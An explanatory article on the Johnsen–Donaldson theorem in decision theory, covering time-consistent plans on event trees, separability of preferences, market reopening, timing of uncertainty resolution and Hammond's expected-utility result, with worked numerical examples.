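# The Johnsen–Donaldson theorem on time-consistent plans under uncertainty

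## Why might an agent abandon its own plan when nothing unexpected has happened?

An agent may abandon its plan, even when events unfold as it foresaw, if it ranks its options differently once a future arrives than it did when it made the plan. The Johnsen–Donaldson theorem identifies the preferences with which an agent will still want to carry out its plan. In *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans* (*Econometrica*, 1985), Thore Johnsen and John Donaldson found that these preferences must be separable in a particular sense: each possible future may affect the value of a whole plan only through the value the agent will itself give to that future once it arrives.

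### Plans on an event tree

Economists draw uncertainty as an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is one way things may turn out. Suppose a couple are planning their Saturday on Friday. It will be sunny or it will rain, so their tree has two branches. If it is sunny, they could take a boat trip or go for a walk, and if it rains, they could go to a concert or stay at home. A plan specifies a choice for every branch, so "boat trip if sunny, concert if wet" is one of their four possible plans. The couple's ranking of these whole plans on Friday is their ex ante preference. By Saturday morning they know the weather, so they only have to rank the boat trip against the walk, or the concert against staying at home. That second ranking is their conditional preference.

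Preferences are time consistent, or dynamically consistent, when the two rankings agree. Kubler, Selden and Wei use a version of Johnsen and Donaldson's definition in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (2026). It applies to two plans that differ only in what follows one branch. If the agent likes the first plan at least as much as the second beforehand, it must also like the first plan's continuation at least as much on reaching that branch. So if the couple prefer "boat trip, concert" to "walk, concert" on Friday, they should still prefer the boat trip to the walk on a sunny Saturday.

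Under the definition, they can change the plan without inconsistency if something happens that was not on their tree, such as the boat sinking overnight. Abandoning the plan once they learn the weather would be inconsistent, because they knew on Friday that they would learn it and had already decided what to do in either case.

### Tastes that shift as time passes

An agent may abandon its plan simply because the passage of time changes what it wants. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, left out uncertainty and found that a person who chooses the best path of consumption today will generally not stick to it later, when free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as expected.

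An agent may abandon its plan because of how it discounts the future. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next September 26. A person may care more about it because the date is a birthday, or less because it is months away. The birthday matters just as much as it approaches, so it causes no conflict. But as the wait gets shorter, the person may give the champagne more weight than they did when they made the plan.

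A saver has 210 to spend over three years, earns no interest, and has logarithmic utility (each further unit of spending adds less than the one before). The saver gives a weight of 1 to spending in the current year, 0.6 to the next year and 0.5 to the year after. With logarithmic utility, the best plan is proportional to the weights, so the saver plans to spend 100, 60 and 50. A year later, 110 remains. The second year now has a weight of 1 and the third has 0.6, so the saver wants to spend 68.75 and leave 41.25 instead of following the planned split of 60 and 50. If the weights had instead fallen by the same factor each year, to 1, 0.6 and 0.36, a saver with 196 would have planned to spend 100, 60 and 36, and a year later would still have chosen to split the remaining 96 into 60 and 36. Strotz proved that, in his setting, only discounting at a constant rate makes the saver keep to the original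 plan, and he called this the harmony case.

For people whose later preferences conflict with their original plans, Strotz described two remedies. They can bind themselves in advance, as savers do with insurance policies that are costly to abandon, or they can choose only among plans they will actually follow. Robert Pollak reworked the second remedy in 1968. He thought Strotz's solution was faulty, and Strotz apparently accepted the criticism, according to the economist José Encarnacion.

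Pollak's work also gave the field two standard types of agent. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, carries out today's part, and then chooses afresh tomorrow. A sophisticated agent works backwards. In the three-period version in Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (2015), this agent first works out how its later self would divide each amount it might inherit, and then decides how much to spend today. The two agents usually follow different spending paths. Pollak noticed that the paths coincide under logarithmic utility, because the later self spends a fixed share of what is left, so foreseeing the split gives no reason to leave more or less. The saver with 210 spends 100, 68.75 and 41.25 whether naive or sophisticated.

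Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, found that naive planning is consistent only if the future is functionally separable from the present. As Selden and Wei restate the condition, once first-period consumption is fixed, the first-period utility function must rank the remaining options in the same order as the second-period function will, though the two functions may assign them different values.

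### Preferences that tie one branch to another

A couple who discount the future at a constant rate may still abandon their plan if they hate missing out. Suppose they plan a walk for Saturday if it is sunny, rather than a boat trip, because missing a boat trip would make a rainy evening at home feel worse. Once Saturday turns out sunny, rain can no longer disappoint them, and they would rather take the boat.

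Their tastes have not changed since Friday, and sunshine was one of the two outcomes they had planned for. The plan fails because their Friday ranking of the boat trip and the walk depended on what they would do if it rained, while their Saturday ranking does not. If they had planned a concert for rain, they might have chosen the boat trip for sunshine from the start. The 1985 theorem addresses this source of inconsistency, which exists only under uncertainty.

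### Must markets reopen?

Economists came to the problem by studying markets. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu extended the theory of market equilibrium to time and uncertainty by treating the same good in different circumstances as different goods. For example, an umbrella delivered on Saturday if it rains is a different good from one delivered on Saturday if the sun shines. If people can trade every such good today, they can settle their whole future in one round of contracts. It seems to follow that nobody would trade if the markets reopened later.

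Fratini (2020), in *Interest, profit and saving in Arrow-Debreu equilibrium models*, accepts this reasoning for a reopening that nobody foresaw, but objects that traders who do foresee one will form expectations about the later prices and speculate on them. Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *Arrow-Debreu Preferences and the Reopening of Contingent Claims Markets*, had already raised a more basic difficulty, which is that people may want different things by the time markets reopen, even if the reopening surprises everybody. The same problem appears in the later note, whose record in the MaRDI portal, a mathematical database, lists "nonmarket reopening property" as a keyword.

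Their example has three periods and two agents who agree on all the probabilities. In period two either event e′ or event e″ occurs, each with probability 0.5. After e′, period three brings state s′ or state s″, each with an overall probability of 0.25. After e″ it brings s‴ for certain. Write c for consumption in period one, x′ and x″ for consumption in period two after e′ and e″, and z′, z″ and z‴ for consumption in the three final states. Agent 1's utility is

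−(1/c)² − (0.5/x′ + 0.5/x″)² − (0.25/z′ + 0.25/z″ + 0.5/z‴)².

In words, agent 1 takes the expected reciprocal of consumption in each period, squares it, and wants the sum of the squares to be as small as possible. The function has the ordinary virtues: more consumption is always better, and the agent dislikes risk within a period. Agent 2 maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of outcomes, with the function

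−1/c − 0.5/x′ − 0.5/x″ − 0.25/z′ − 0.25/z″ − 0.5/z‴.

Donaldson and Selden leave the consumption levels general. The ones below make the effect easy to follow.

| Point on the tree | Probability | Agent 1 consumes | Agent 2 consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Period two, after e′ | 0.5 | 1 | 2/√3 (about 1.15) |
| Period two, after e″ | 0.5 | 2 | 4/√3 (about 2.31) |
| Period three, s′ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
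| Period three, s″ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Period three, s‴ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With these plans, the agents have nothing to gain from trade in period one because they have the same marginal rate of substitution (the amount of one good an agent would give up for a little more of another) for every pair of goods in the table. For example, a small addition to x′ raises agent 1's utility at the rate 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75, where the first 0.75 is the expected reciprocal of consumption in period two. A small addition to z′ raises it at the rate 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5. Agent 1 would therefore give up 1.5 units in s′ for one unit in period two after e′. Agent 2's rate is also 1.5.

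Now e′ occurs. Both agents update their probabilities, so e′ is certain and s′ and s″ each have probability 0.5. Agent 1's utility over what remains becomes −(1/x′)² − (0.5/z′ + 0.5/z″)². Its marginal utility is 2 for period-two consumption and 1 for consumption in s′, so the marginal rate of substitution has risen from 1.5 to 2. Agent 2's marginal rate of substitution stays at 1.5, because updating doubles every weight on the e′ branch and leaves their ratios unchanged.

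So the agents want to trade again. Agent 2 could give up 0.01 units of period-two consumption for 0.0175 units in s′, and both would be better off. Agent 1 would have refused that swap in period one, because 0.01 units after e′ were then worth only about 0.015 units in s′.

The reopening comes from the square in agent 1's utility, not from differences of opinion. Two units of consumption after e″ lower the expected reciprocal for the whole of period two, which makes extra consumption after e′ seem less urgent. When e″ is ruled out, the urgency returns. If x″ were 1 instead of 2, agent 1's rate would be 2 both before and after the event, and if x″ were 0.5, the rate beforehand would be 3. Donaldson and Selden compare their result with a 1973 finding by Ross Starr that, among expected-utility maximisers, the allocations markets reach before and after the event agree if and only if everybody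 holds the same beliefs. In the example, everybody holds the same beliefs, but the allocations still differ.

The conflict vanishes for some plans because of the form of Agent 1's utility. Kubler and colleagues study this type of utility, in which the agent reduces each period's risky consumption to a certainty equivalent and then adds up over time. They prove that such preferences are time consistent only over plans that meet a condition on consumption growth. From every point the agent might reach at a given date, growth to the next date must offer equally good prospects, judged by the agent's own attitude to risk. When x″ is 1, consumption stays level after both events, so the plan meets the condition. When x″ is 2, consumption stays level after e′ but halves after e″, so the plan fails it.

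### Three ways out

Agent 1 could keep the original plan if its preferences after e′ still took account of e″. Donaldson and Selden read the standard theory this way. If the consumption planned for e″ stays fixed at 2 and the formula keeps the old probabilities, agent 1's rate remains 1.5. They find this arbitrary, because the agent would be ignoring information it is certain to have. That objection applies more to the outdated probabilities than to the lost consumption, since a person can know that e″ did not happen and still mind having missed it. Ruling this out means assuming independence from unrealised alternatives, the condition that what would have happened on other branches does not affect present preferences.

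Agent 1 could instead let its preferences change over time and revise the plan. Blackorby and colleagues warn that if it does so naively, its behaviour in hindsight makes no sense from any point of view. A sophisticated agent 1 would foresee the revision and plan for it. Its plan would then need no changes, although Donaldson and Selden note that in general no transitive ranking of plans in period one would select it. The agent also doesn't get the plan it would have chosen if it could carry it out regardless, which is known as resolute choice. The resulting loss may be modest. Using a calibrated process for asset prices and assuming high risk aversion, Kubler and colleagues put the welfare loss at about 1% for investors moderately willing to shift consumption between dates, and about 4% for those much more willing.

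The remaining possibility is to restrict preferences so that the conflict never arises. David Cass, who had been one of Johnsen's advisers at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Utility-Based Utility* (2008) that the standard theory had always needed such a restriction. He considered a single market for all contingent goods a useful fiction, standing in for the markets people trade in one after another, which works only if their utilities are consistent over time. Debreu's statement that his approach allowed fully general utility functions was therefore formally correct but misleading.

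Expected utility is one restriction that works, as agent 2 shows, and Cass believed that many economists thought it was the only one. Donaldson and Selden's example does not show whether it is, because it compares expected utility with a single alternative. Chew and Epstein (1989) credit the 1985 note with showing that consistency alone does not require expected utility.

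## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

The theorem states that plans are time consistent if and only if the value of a plan today depends on each branch only through the utility the agent will assign to that branch on reaching it, and always rises with that utility. The main idea of the proof is that once the agent reaches a branch, their ranking of the options there does not depend on the other branches. Today's ranking of those options must agree with the later one, so it cannot depend on the other branches either.

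### The two-period case

Suppose there are two periods, today and tomorrow, and one of S possible states will occur tomorrow. A plan is a list x = (x0, x1, …, xS), where x0 is consumption today and xs is consumption tomorrow if state s occurs. Each xs can be a bundle of several goods. Today the agent ranks whole plans by a utility function U(x). Once state s has occurred, it ranks what remains by another utility function, us(x0, xs).

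This set-up already contains two assumptions. The agent can compare any two options and never ranks them in a circle, because utility functions represent the rankings. The agent's preferences are independent of unrealised alternatives, because uₛ depends on x₀ and xₛ but on nothing from the other states. The theorem also assumes strict monotonicity, meaning that more of any good is always better.

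Under these assumptions, plans are time consistent if and only if

U(x) = W(x0, u1(x0, x1), …, uS(x0, xS)),

where W is strictly increasing in every us. The functions u1 to uS score each branch as the agent will score it on arrival, and W combines those scores with today's consumption. Tomorrow's consumption in state s affects U only through us.

Suppose the couple planning their Saturday will give a boat trip 6 and a walk 4 if it is sunny, and a concert 5 and an evening at home 2 if it rains. On Friday they add the scores for the two kinds of weather, then add the lower score again because they worry more about the worse outcome. Their four plans get these values:

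| | Concert if it rains | Home if it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Boat trip if sunny | 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 |
| Walk if sunny | 4 + 5 + 4 = 13 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 |

The boat trip beats the walk by 3 points if they plan a concert for rain and by 2 points if they plan to stay at home. Their plan for rain changes how much better the boat trip is, but the boat trip is always better. Weak separability means that the ranking of options within one branch doesn't depend on the plan for the other branches, as is the case here. The couple who hate missing out violate it, because their plan for rain can reverse their ranking of the boat trip and the walk, and no function W can produce that reversal.

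### Why consistency requires this form

The proof uses a two-way version of time consistency. When two plans differ only in state s, the agent must like the first at least as much as the second today if and only if it will like the first plan's continuation at least as much in state s. *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) states the condition this way and points out that an agent who violated it would have some chance of regretting its choice.

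The one-way definition, from today's ranking to tomorrow's, gives the same result if utility is continuous, meaning that it never jumps when consumption changes slightly. Suppose the agent will be indifferent between options a and b in state s, but today strictly prefers the plan containing a. We can add a small enough amount of consumption to b that the plan containing a is still better today. In state s the agent will now strictly prefer the improved b, so its preferences violate the one-way definition too.

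With the rest of the plan fixed, today's ranking of a and b must match the ranking by u_s. Since u_s does not depend on the other branches, changing them cannot change today's ranking, so today's preferences are weakly separable.

It remains to show that W exists. Suppose two plans, x and y, have the same consumption today, and the agent will be indifferent between their continuations in every state. We can turn x into y one branch at a time, replacing x1 with y1, then x2 with y2, and so on. Each replacement swaps a continuation for one the agent will rate equally, so by consistency it leaves U unchanged. After S replacements, U(x) = U(y). Today's consumption and the S branch utilities therefore determine U, and W is the function that takes them to U.

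W is also strictly increasing. If one branch gets a better continuation and the others stay the same, the agent will prefer the new continuation when it reaches that branch, so by consistency it must prefer the new plan today.

Because branches can be replaced one at a time, researchers can also define consistency by comparing all the branches together. Suppose two plans have the same consumption today, and in every state the agent will like the first plan's continuation at least as much as the second's. In a 2019 draft, Kubler and colleagues require that the agent then like the first plan at least as much now. They note that this is equivalent to the 1985 definition in their setting.

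Without independence from unrealised alternatives, the theorem would not rule anything out, because an agent with any U could stay consistent by continuing to take account of branches that can no longer occur.

### Why this form is enough

Suppose U has the required form, and compare two plans that differ only in state s. They have the same x_0 and the same utilities for every other branch. Because W is strictly increasing, the agent ranks the plans today exactly as u_s will rank their continuations.

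An agent who chooses the best available plan will therefore have no reason to change it. Suppose that in state s the agent found a better option that had been available from the start. Including it in the original plan would have raised u_s, and therefore U, so the original plan would not have been the best one.

W has to be strictly increasing for this to work. Suppose the couple judged each plan only by its lower score. With an evening at home planned for rain, the plan would have a value of 2 whether they chose the boat trip or the walk for sun. They could therefore plan the walk on Friday, yet prefer the boat trip on a sunny Saturday. *Recursive utility and preferences for information* (Skiadas, 1998) allows such worst-case rules under a broader definition of recursive utility, but these rules fail the 1985 condition.

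The form also explains why markets need not reopen. When utility is smooth, a little more of good i in state s raises U at the rate

(∂W/∂us) × (∂us/∂xsi).

For two goods in the same state, the first factor is the same, so it cancels from the marginal rate of substitution, leaving the rate the agent will have once the state arrives. If trade today makes everyone's rates equal, they will still be equal tomorrow. Agent 1's utility in the market example is not weakly separable, because it squares a sum containing consumption after both e′ and e″.

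The 1985 condition restricts only preferences, so it ensures consistency at all prices. Haller (1990), in *Non-market reopening, time-consistent plans and the structure of intertemporal preferences*, returned to the connection with markets. Dominiak, Eichberger and Lefort (2012), in *Agreeable trade with pessimism and optimism*, followed Haller in examining how the way people update their preferences after public news affects whether they renegotiate their original contracts.

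### When the condition rules nothing out

If each branch contains a single good and then ends, monotonicity alone makes the agent consistent. Let xs be an amount of money. Both today and tomorrow, the agent prefers more money in state s to less, so the two rankings always agree. Any strictly increasing U then has the required form, with us equal to xs and W equal to U.

A bet that pays one sum if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails therefore cannot reveal a violation, however strange the agent's attitude to risk. An agent can violate the condition only when there is a choice to make within a branch, such as how to divide a budget between food and travel, whether to spend now or later, or which further gamble to take. The market example needs a third period because without it even agent 1 would be consistent.

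### Habits are allowed

Because us contains x0, what the agent consumes today can change what it wants tomorrow. Suppose it has 12 to spend on food and travel in state s, each costing 1 per unit, and rich meals today make it want more food tomorrow. Let its utility in that state be

log(food − x0/2) + log(travel).

The agent will buy 7 units of food and 5 of travel if x0 is 4, and 8 of food and 4 of travel if x0 is 8. This difference is not time inconsistency, because an agent that plans to consume 8 today can foresee the habit, so its plan already includes 8 units of food and 4 of travel.

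The theorem thus allows tomorrow's preferences to depend on what the agent has consumed, such as a meal, but not on what it would have consumed in a state that did not occur. Chew and Epstein make the same two assumptions. Cass leaves out the effect of past consumption because he thought that including it would make choosing a plan look too much like choosing which habits to form.

Current work often adds stronger restrictions. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) assume history independence, meaning that a shared past does not affect how the agent ranks what comes next. They also assume stationarity, meaning that moving all the options to a later date leaves their ranking unchanged. They list both separately from dynamic consistency, and the 1985 theorem needs neither assumption.

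### Utility without probabilities

The couple scored their plans without saying how likely rain was. The theorem does not require an agent to have probabilities, though the agent may use them in W. The agent also need not add up utilities across states or have the same utility function in each state. For example, a person may value an umbrella in the rain and have no use for it in the sun.

Cass built his own theory around this freedom. In his "utility-based utility", present utility depends on consumption today and on the household's utility in each state tomorrow. Discounted expected utility is the special case in which W is linear in those future utilities. Cass had almost finished his paper when he searched the literature and found that Johnsen and Donaldson had reached the same form. He had assumed the form and explored its consequences. He credited their earlier note with proving that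 it is both necessary and sufficient for consistency.

One of those consequences concerns uncertainty that changes nobody's tastes or resources. Economists' standard example is sunspots. Cass could describe such uncertainty without probabilities by assuming that each household has the same future utility function in every state, and that swapping the states' labels doesn't change the value of its plan. Under expected utility, these assumptions would require the states to be equally probable.

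He then proved that in a competitive equilibrium with complete markets, sunspots do not affect what anybody consumes. If they did, every household could instead consume its average across the states, which is feasible because total resources are the same in every state. By symmetry, a household is indifferent between its original plan and the versions that rotate its consumption through the states. Because utility is concave, which means it favours averages over extremes, the household likes the average at least as much as the original plan, and likes it more if its consumption varied. But in a competitive equilibrium, no household can be made better off without making another worse off, so consumption cannot have varied.

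### More than two periods

To extend the theorem to a longer event tree, start at the end and work backwards. At a final point, the agent's utility depends only on its consumption there, and perhaps on its past. One date earlier, the agent faces the two-period problem. Another date back, treat everything that follows each branch as a single bundle and apply the two-period result again. If n is a point on the tree and n1, …, nk are the points that may come next, then, leaving out past consumption to keep the notation short,

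V(n) = Wn(x(n), V(n1), …, V(nk)).

Here V(n) is the utility of everything from n onwards, and Wn is strictly increasing in the utilities of the points that follow n. Economists call this a recursive representation. Cass compares the reasoning to subgame perfection in game theory, in which players choose their moves by reasoning backwards from the end.

Suppose an agent uses the couple's rule at every step, adding the utilities of the two possible futures and then adding the lower one again. One branch leads to final utilities of 6 and 2, so its value is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. The other leads to 5 and 4, so its value is 5 + 4 + 4 = 13. The whole plan is worth 10 + 13 + 10 = 33. If the final utility of 2 rises to 3, the value of the first branch rises to 12 and that of the plan to 37. An improvement at any point raises the utility at each earlier point, so a change that makes a continuation better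 also makes the whole plan better.

This proof needs a last date. Cass doubted that his general form could be extended straightforwardly to an infinite future, although some special cases can, including expected utility. He preferred to stop at a finite date and include an estimate of the future utility from whatever the household still owned then.

The theorem also leaves out any preference about when uncertainty resolves. Skiadas describes a lottery in which a coin is tossed every day for ten years and each head pays $100. If all the coins were tossed today but the payment dates stayed the same, the payments in each state would be identical. The two lotteries are therefore equivalent in any theory based only on those payments, though a person might well prefer one. According to Skiadas, Johnsen and Donaldson conjectured that their approach could accommodate such preferences. He confirmed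 this by letting the agent choose between pairs, each consisting of a consumption plan and a schedule for learning the state.

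## Does time consistency force an agent to maximise expected utility?

Time consistency does not force an agent to maximise expected utility. An agent can satisfy Johnsen and Donaldson's 1985 condition, and never want to revise a plan, while treating probabilities in ways that expected utility rules out. Deriving expected utility also requires the assumption that the agent does not care when uncertainty resolves. Some proofs make this assumption explicitly, while others make it implicitly by requiring consistency on every possible event tree.

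### One gamble valued in two ways

Suppose an agent values money linearly but is pessimistic about probabilities. It values a gamble by starting from the worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. An even chance of 100 or 0 is therefore worth 0.5² × 100 = 25. This rule is a rank-dependent utility model, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others.

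An agent tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent then chooses between A, a second toss for 100 or 0, and B, a certain 30. If it lands tails, the agent gets 100.

The agent could value its plans stage by stage. After heads, A is worth 25 and B is worth 30. The plan to take A is then an even chance of 25 or 100, worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75, and the plan to take B is worth 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. So the agent plans to take B and still chooses it after heads.

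The agent could instead multiply out the probabilities first. The plan with A gives 100 with probability 0.75, so it is worth 0.75² × 100 = 56.25. The plan with B is still worth 47.5. The agent therefore plans to take A, but after heads A is worth 25 and B is worth 30, so it prefers B.

| Payoff on tails | Method | Plan with A | Plan with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Stage by stage | 43.75 | 47.5 |
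| 100 | Final probabilities | 56.25 | 47.5 |
| 0 | Stage by stage | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 0 | Final probabilities | 6.25 | 7.5 |

If tails pays 0, the agent chooses B under both methods. An agent who looks only at final probabilities prefers B to A when each is mixed equally with a payoff of 0, but A to B when each is mixed equally with 100. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers.

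The stage-by-stage agent is time consistent. It values a plan at three quarters of the lower branch value plus one quarter of the higher, and this total rises with both branch values, as the 1985 theorem requires. But the agent does not maximise expected utility, because it values a 75% chance of 100 at 56.25 if a single draw decides the outcome and at 43.75 if two tosses do.

Nebout (2014) points out that economists use "dynamic consistency" for two properties: an agent is indifferent to when uncertainty resolves, and its plans survive re-evaluation. These are equivalent under expected utility but not otherwise. The stage-by-stage agent here has only the second property.

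The agent might still want A after heads if it kept the final-probability method but changed its weights. Stomper and Vierø (2015), in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, studied a rule of this kind, in which the agent ranks the remaining payoffs as if the other branch had offered a fixed benchmark payoff. With a benchmark of 100 on tails, A is worth about 41.7 after heads, so the agent carries out its plan. But if tails actually pays 0, the agent plans B, and the same benchmark makes it choose A after heads. Stomper and Vierø found that stage-by-stage and overall values agree only if the benchmark matches the event the agent learns about and every outcome on one branch is at least as good as every outcome on the other. They consider these conditions so restrictive that the result is close to an impossibility theorem.

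### Adding indifference to timing

Chew and Epstein identified the missing premise. In their model, the agent consumes c in period one and faces a lottery over consumption in period two. Let m, m′ and q be such lotteries, and let U1 and U2 be the agent's utilities in the two periods. Write α[c, m] + (1 − α)[c, q] for a random draw in period one that gives the agent m with probability α and q otherwise.

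Their consistency condition is that, for every α strictly between 0 and 1,

U2(c; m) ≥ U2(c; m′) if and only if U1(α[c, m] + (1 − α)[c, q]) ≥ U1(α[c, m′] + (1 − α)[c, q]).

This condition links two utility functions, whereas the independence axiom concerns only one. Timing indifference closes the gap:

U1(α[c, m] + (1 − α)[c, q]) = U1([c, αm + (1 − α)q]).

On the left, the agent learns in period one which lottery it faces, while on the right, the coin toss happens in period two. The final probabilities are the same.

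Chew and Epstein's first theorem states that if preferences satisfy continuity, consistency and timing indifference, the agent maximises expected utility in period two. The proof takes two lotteries, m and m′, that the agent will find equally good in period two, and shows that mixing each with q leaves them equally good:

1. By timing indifference, the late mixture of m and q is as good as the early one.
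2. By consistency, the early mixture of m and q is as good as the early mixture of m′ and q.
3. By timing indifference, the early mixture of m′ and q is as good as the late one.
4. The two late mixtures are therefore equally good in period one, and by consistency they are equally good in period two.

That is the independence axiom for indifferent lotteries, and with continuity it gives expected utility.

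The theorem leaves period-one preferences open. With more periods, the same argument covers every period after the first. If the model's first period is itself a later moment in an agent's life, a version of the model that starts one period earlier covers that period too, so the agent maximises expected utility throughout.

The pessimistic agent cannot satisfy both time consistency and timing indifference. It keeps only consistency if it values plans stage by stage, and only timing indifference if it values them by final probabilities.

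### Agents who care when they find out

Chew and Epstein think it is not irrational to care about when one learns an outcome. They describe a doctoral student about to leave for a month's paid holiday in France, whose exams have been graded but whose result has not been announced. The student cannot use the result while away. Some people would want to know before leaving, others would rather wait, and neither preference seems wrong.

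David Kreps and Evan Porteus had built a model of such preferences in 1978. At each date, utility is

V = F(c, expected value of tomorrow's V),

where F increases with both arguments. A better future on any branch raises V, so the agent is time consistent. The curvature of F in its second argument determines the attitude to timing. Suppose passing will give the student a utility of 3 and failing a utility of 1, with equal chances, and F squares the expected future utility. Learning the result now is worth the average of 9 and 1, which is 5. Learning it later is worth 2² = 4, so the student wants to know now. A square root in place of the square would make the student prefer to wait, and a straight line gives ordinary expected utility.

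Kreps and Porteus's agent satisfies the independence axiom within each period, but the pessimistic agent who works stage by stage does not. Time consistency therefore allows larger departures from expected utility than Kreps and Porteus's agent makes.

Slightly weakening timing indifference also allows departures from expected utility. Suppose the student has finished the doctorate and is waiting to hear which of two equally attractive universities has offered a job. Indifference to timing seems more natural here, since neither answer is better news. Chew and Epstein showed that requiring indifference to timing only in such cases, along with a mild monotonicity condition, yields a wider class of preferences that satisfy betweenness, which means that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good. These preferences can accommodate the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices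 that violates expected utility.

Economists mostly use a special case of the Kreps–Porteus model that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, developed around 1990. In one version,

V = (c^(−a) + βM^(−a))^(−1/a), where M = (E[V′^(−b)])^(−1/b).

Here V′ is tomorrow's utility, β is the discount factor, and M is the certainty equivalent of the future, meaning the sure level of utility the agent finds as good as its uncertain prospects. The number b governs risk aversion, and a governs willingness to shift consumption between dates. When a and b are equal, the agent maximises expected utility. When b is larger than a, it prefers to learn outcomes early.

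That preference can be implausibly strong. Kubler and colleagues cite a 2014 calculation by Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki for a leading model of asset prices. With the usual parameters, the consumer would give up about 30% of lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early, even though they could not use the information. Chew and Epstein had called for experiments on timing, and Kubler and colleagues report one by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer (2022). Roughly 40% of the subjects were indifferent to timing. The Epstein–Zin model, the standard model of people who are not indifferent, seems to predict their preferences badly. Among the subjects as a whole, the premiums for early resolution that it predicted from their attitudes to time and risk correlated negatively with the premiums they actually had.

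### One tree or every tree

The 1985 theorem takes the event tree as given. A much stronger requirement is that a single ranking of payoffs be consistent however the information arrives.

Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the pessimistic agent values payoffs by their final probabilities. Squaring gives weights of 5/9 to the worst payoff, 3/9 to the middle one and 1/9 to the best. Compare 0 in state one and 60 in state two with 20 in both:

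| Payoffs in states one and two | State three pays 100 | State three pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 60 | 31.1 | 6.7 |
| 20 and 20 | 28.9 | 8.9 |

The payoff in state three reverses the ranking. If the agent learns the exact state at once, its preferences are still consistent, because each branch contains a single sum of money and the agent always prefers more. But suppose it first learns only whether state three has occurred. If state three has not occurred, the agent must rank (0, 60) against (20, 20), and no ranking that ignores state three can agree with both columns. Whether the agent's preferences are consistent therefore depends on the tree.

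To be consistent on both this tree and one that groups states two and three, the agent's ranking must be separable for two overlapping groups. Overlap is very restrictive. How much extra money in state one makes up for a given loss in state two cannot depend on state three, and how much extra in state three makes up for the same loss cannot depend on state one. State two thus provides a common unit for measuring gains in the other two states. Results by Gérard Debreu (1960) and Terence Gorman (1968) turn this idea into a theorem. With continuity and three or more states that matter, the ranking must have the additive form

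u1(x1) + u2(x2) + u3(x3).

The separability has to be strict, meaning that an improvement within a group always improves the whole. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives counterexamples to Gorman's theorem when strictness is dropped. For example, judging a plan by its worst payoff is separable only in the weaker sense and is not additive. In the 1985 theorem, the separability is strict because W is strictly increasing.

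An additive ranking is more general than expected utility because each state may have its own utility function. But if the states are equally likely and the agent cares only about the probability of each final payoff, the agent must be indifferent to swapping the payoffs in two states. The functions u1, u2 and u3 must then be the same up to an additive constant, so the agent maximises expected utility.

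Agents who depart from expected utility can stay consistent if the set of trees is limited. Sarin and Wakker (1998) studied problems in which the exact sequence of decisions and events matters to the agent. They found that an agent with multiple priors can be consistent while using the same family of models throughout. Such an agent considers several probability distributions and judges each plan by its lowest expected utility. A rank-dependent agent can do this only if it departs from expected utility in at most one stage. The pessimistic agent departs in both stages. It remains consistent when it works stage by stage, but its ranking of whole plans is no longer rank-dependent, because the weight on a payoff depends on the value of the branch it belongs to.

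Consistency on every tree is also not enough by itself to force an agent to maximise expected utility. Suppose state three pays 100. If the pessimistic agent works stage by stage and first learns whether state three has occurred, it values (0, 60) at 15 and (20, 20) at 20, so it prefers (20, 20) both before and after the news. If it learns the exact state at once, it prefers (0, 60). It is consistent on both trees, but it ranks the same payoffs differently on each. The argument for the additive form rules this out by assuming timing indifference, which means that one ranking applies to all trees.

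### Hammond's theorem

Peter Hammond proved the best-known result of this kind in 1988, in a paper that cites the Johnsen–Donaldson note. He started from behaviour in decision trees, which contain points where the agent chooses as well as points where chance does. He assumed three things:

- **Consequentialism:** If two trees make the same consequences available, the agent's behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
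- **Consistency:** At any point in a tree, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- **Unrestricted domain:** The agent's rule covers every finite tree that can be built from the given consequences, as long as every chance branch has a positive probability.

Hammond reviews the following results in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*. When consequences are certain, the agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of them. When the decision trees include known probabilities, the agent's ranking of lotteries must also satisfy the independence axiom. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility. When states are uncertain and have no given probabilities, two further assumptions imply that the agent has subjective probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule.

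The coin toss shows how independence follows. In one tree, the agent tosses the coin and then, on heads, chooses A or B. In another, it chooses at the start between two lotteries: 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, or an even chance of 100 or 30. Both trees offer the same two final lotteries, so by consequentialism the agent must end up with the same one in both. By consistency, it must choose after heads as it would if simply offered A or B. So if it prefers B to A, it must also prefer an even chance of B or 100 to an even chance of A or 100. The same argument works for any two lotteries, any third lottery and any positive probability.

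The argument must assume that the agent has a positive probability of reaching the choice between A and B. If the probability were zero, either choice would lead to the same final lottery, so consequentialism would make both acceptable. Consistency would then make the agent indifferent between any two lotteries.

Both versions of the pessimistic agent fail Hammond's conditions. In the tree where they choose at the start, both take the 75% chance of 100, which they value at 56.25. In the tree where the coin comes first, both take B after heads. But the stage-by-stage version planned to take B and never abandoned a plan. It violates consequentialism only because its preferences depend on the shape of the tree.

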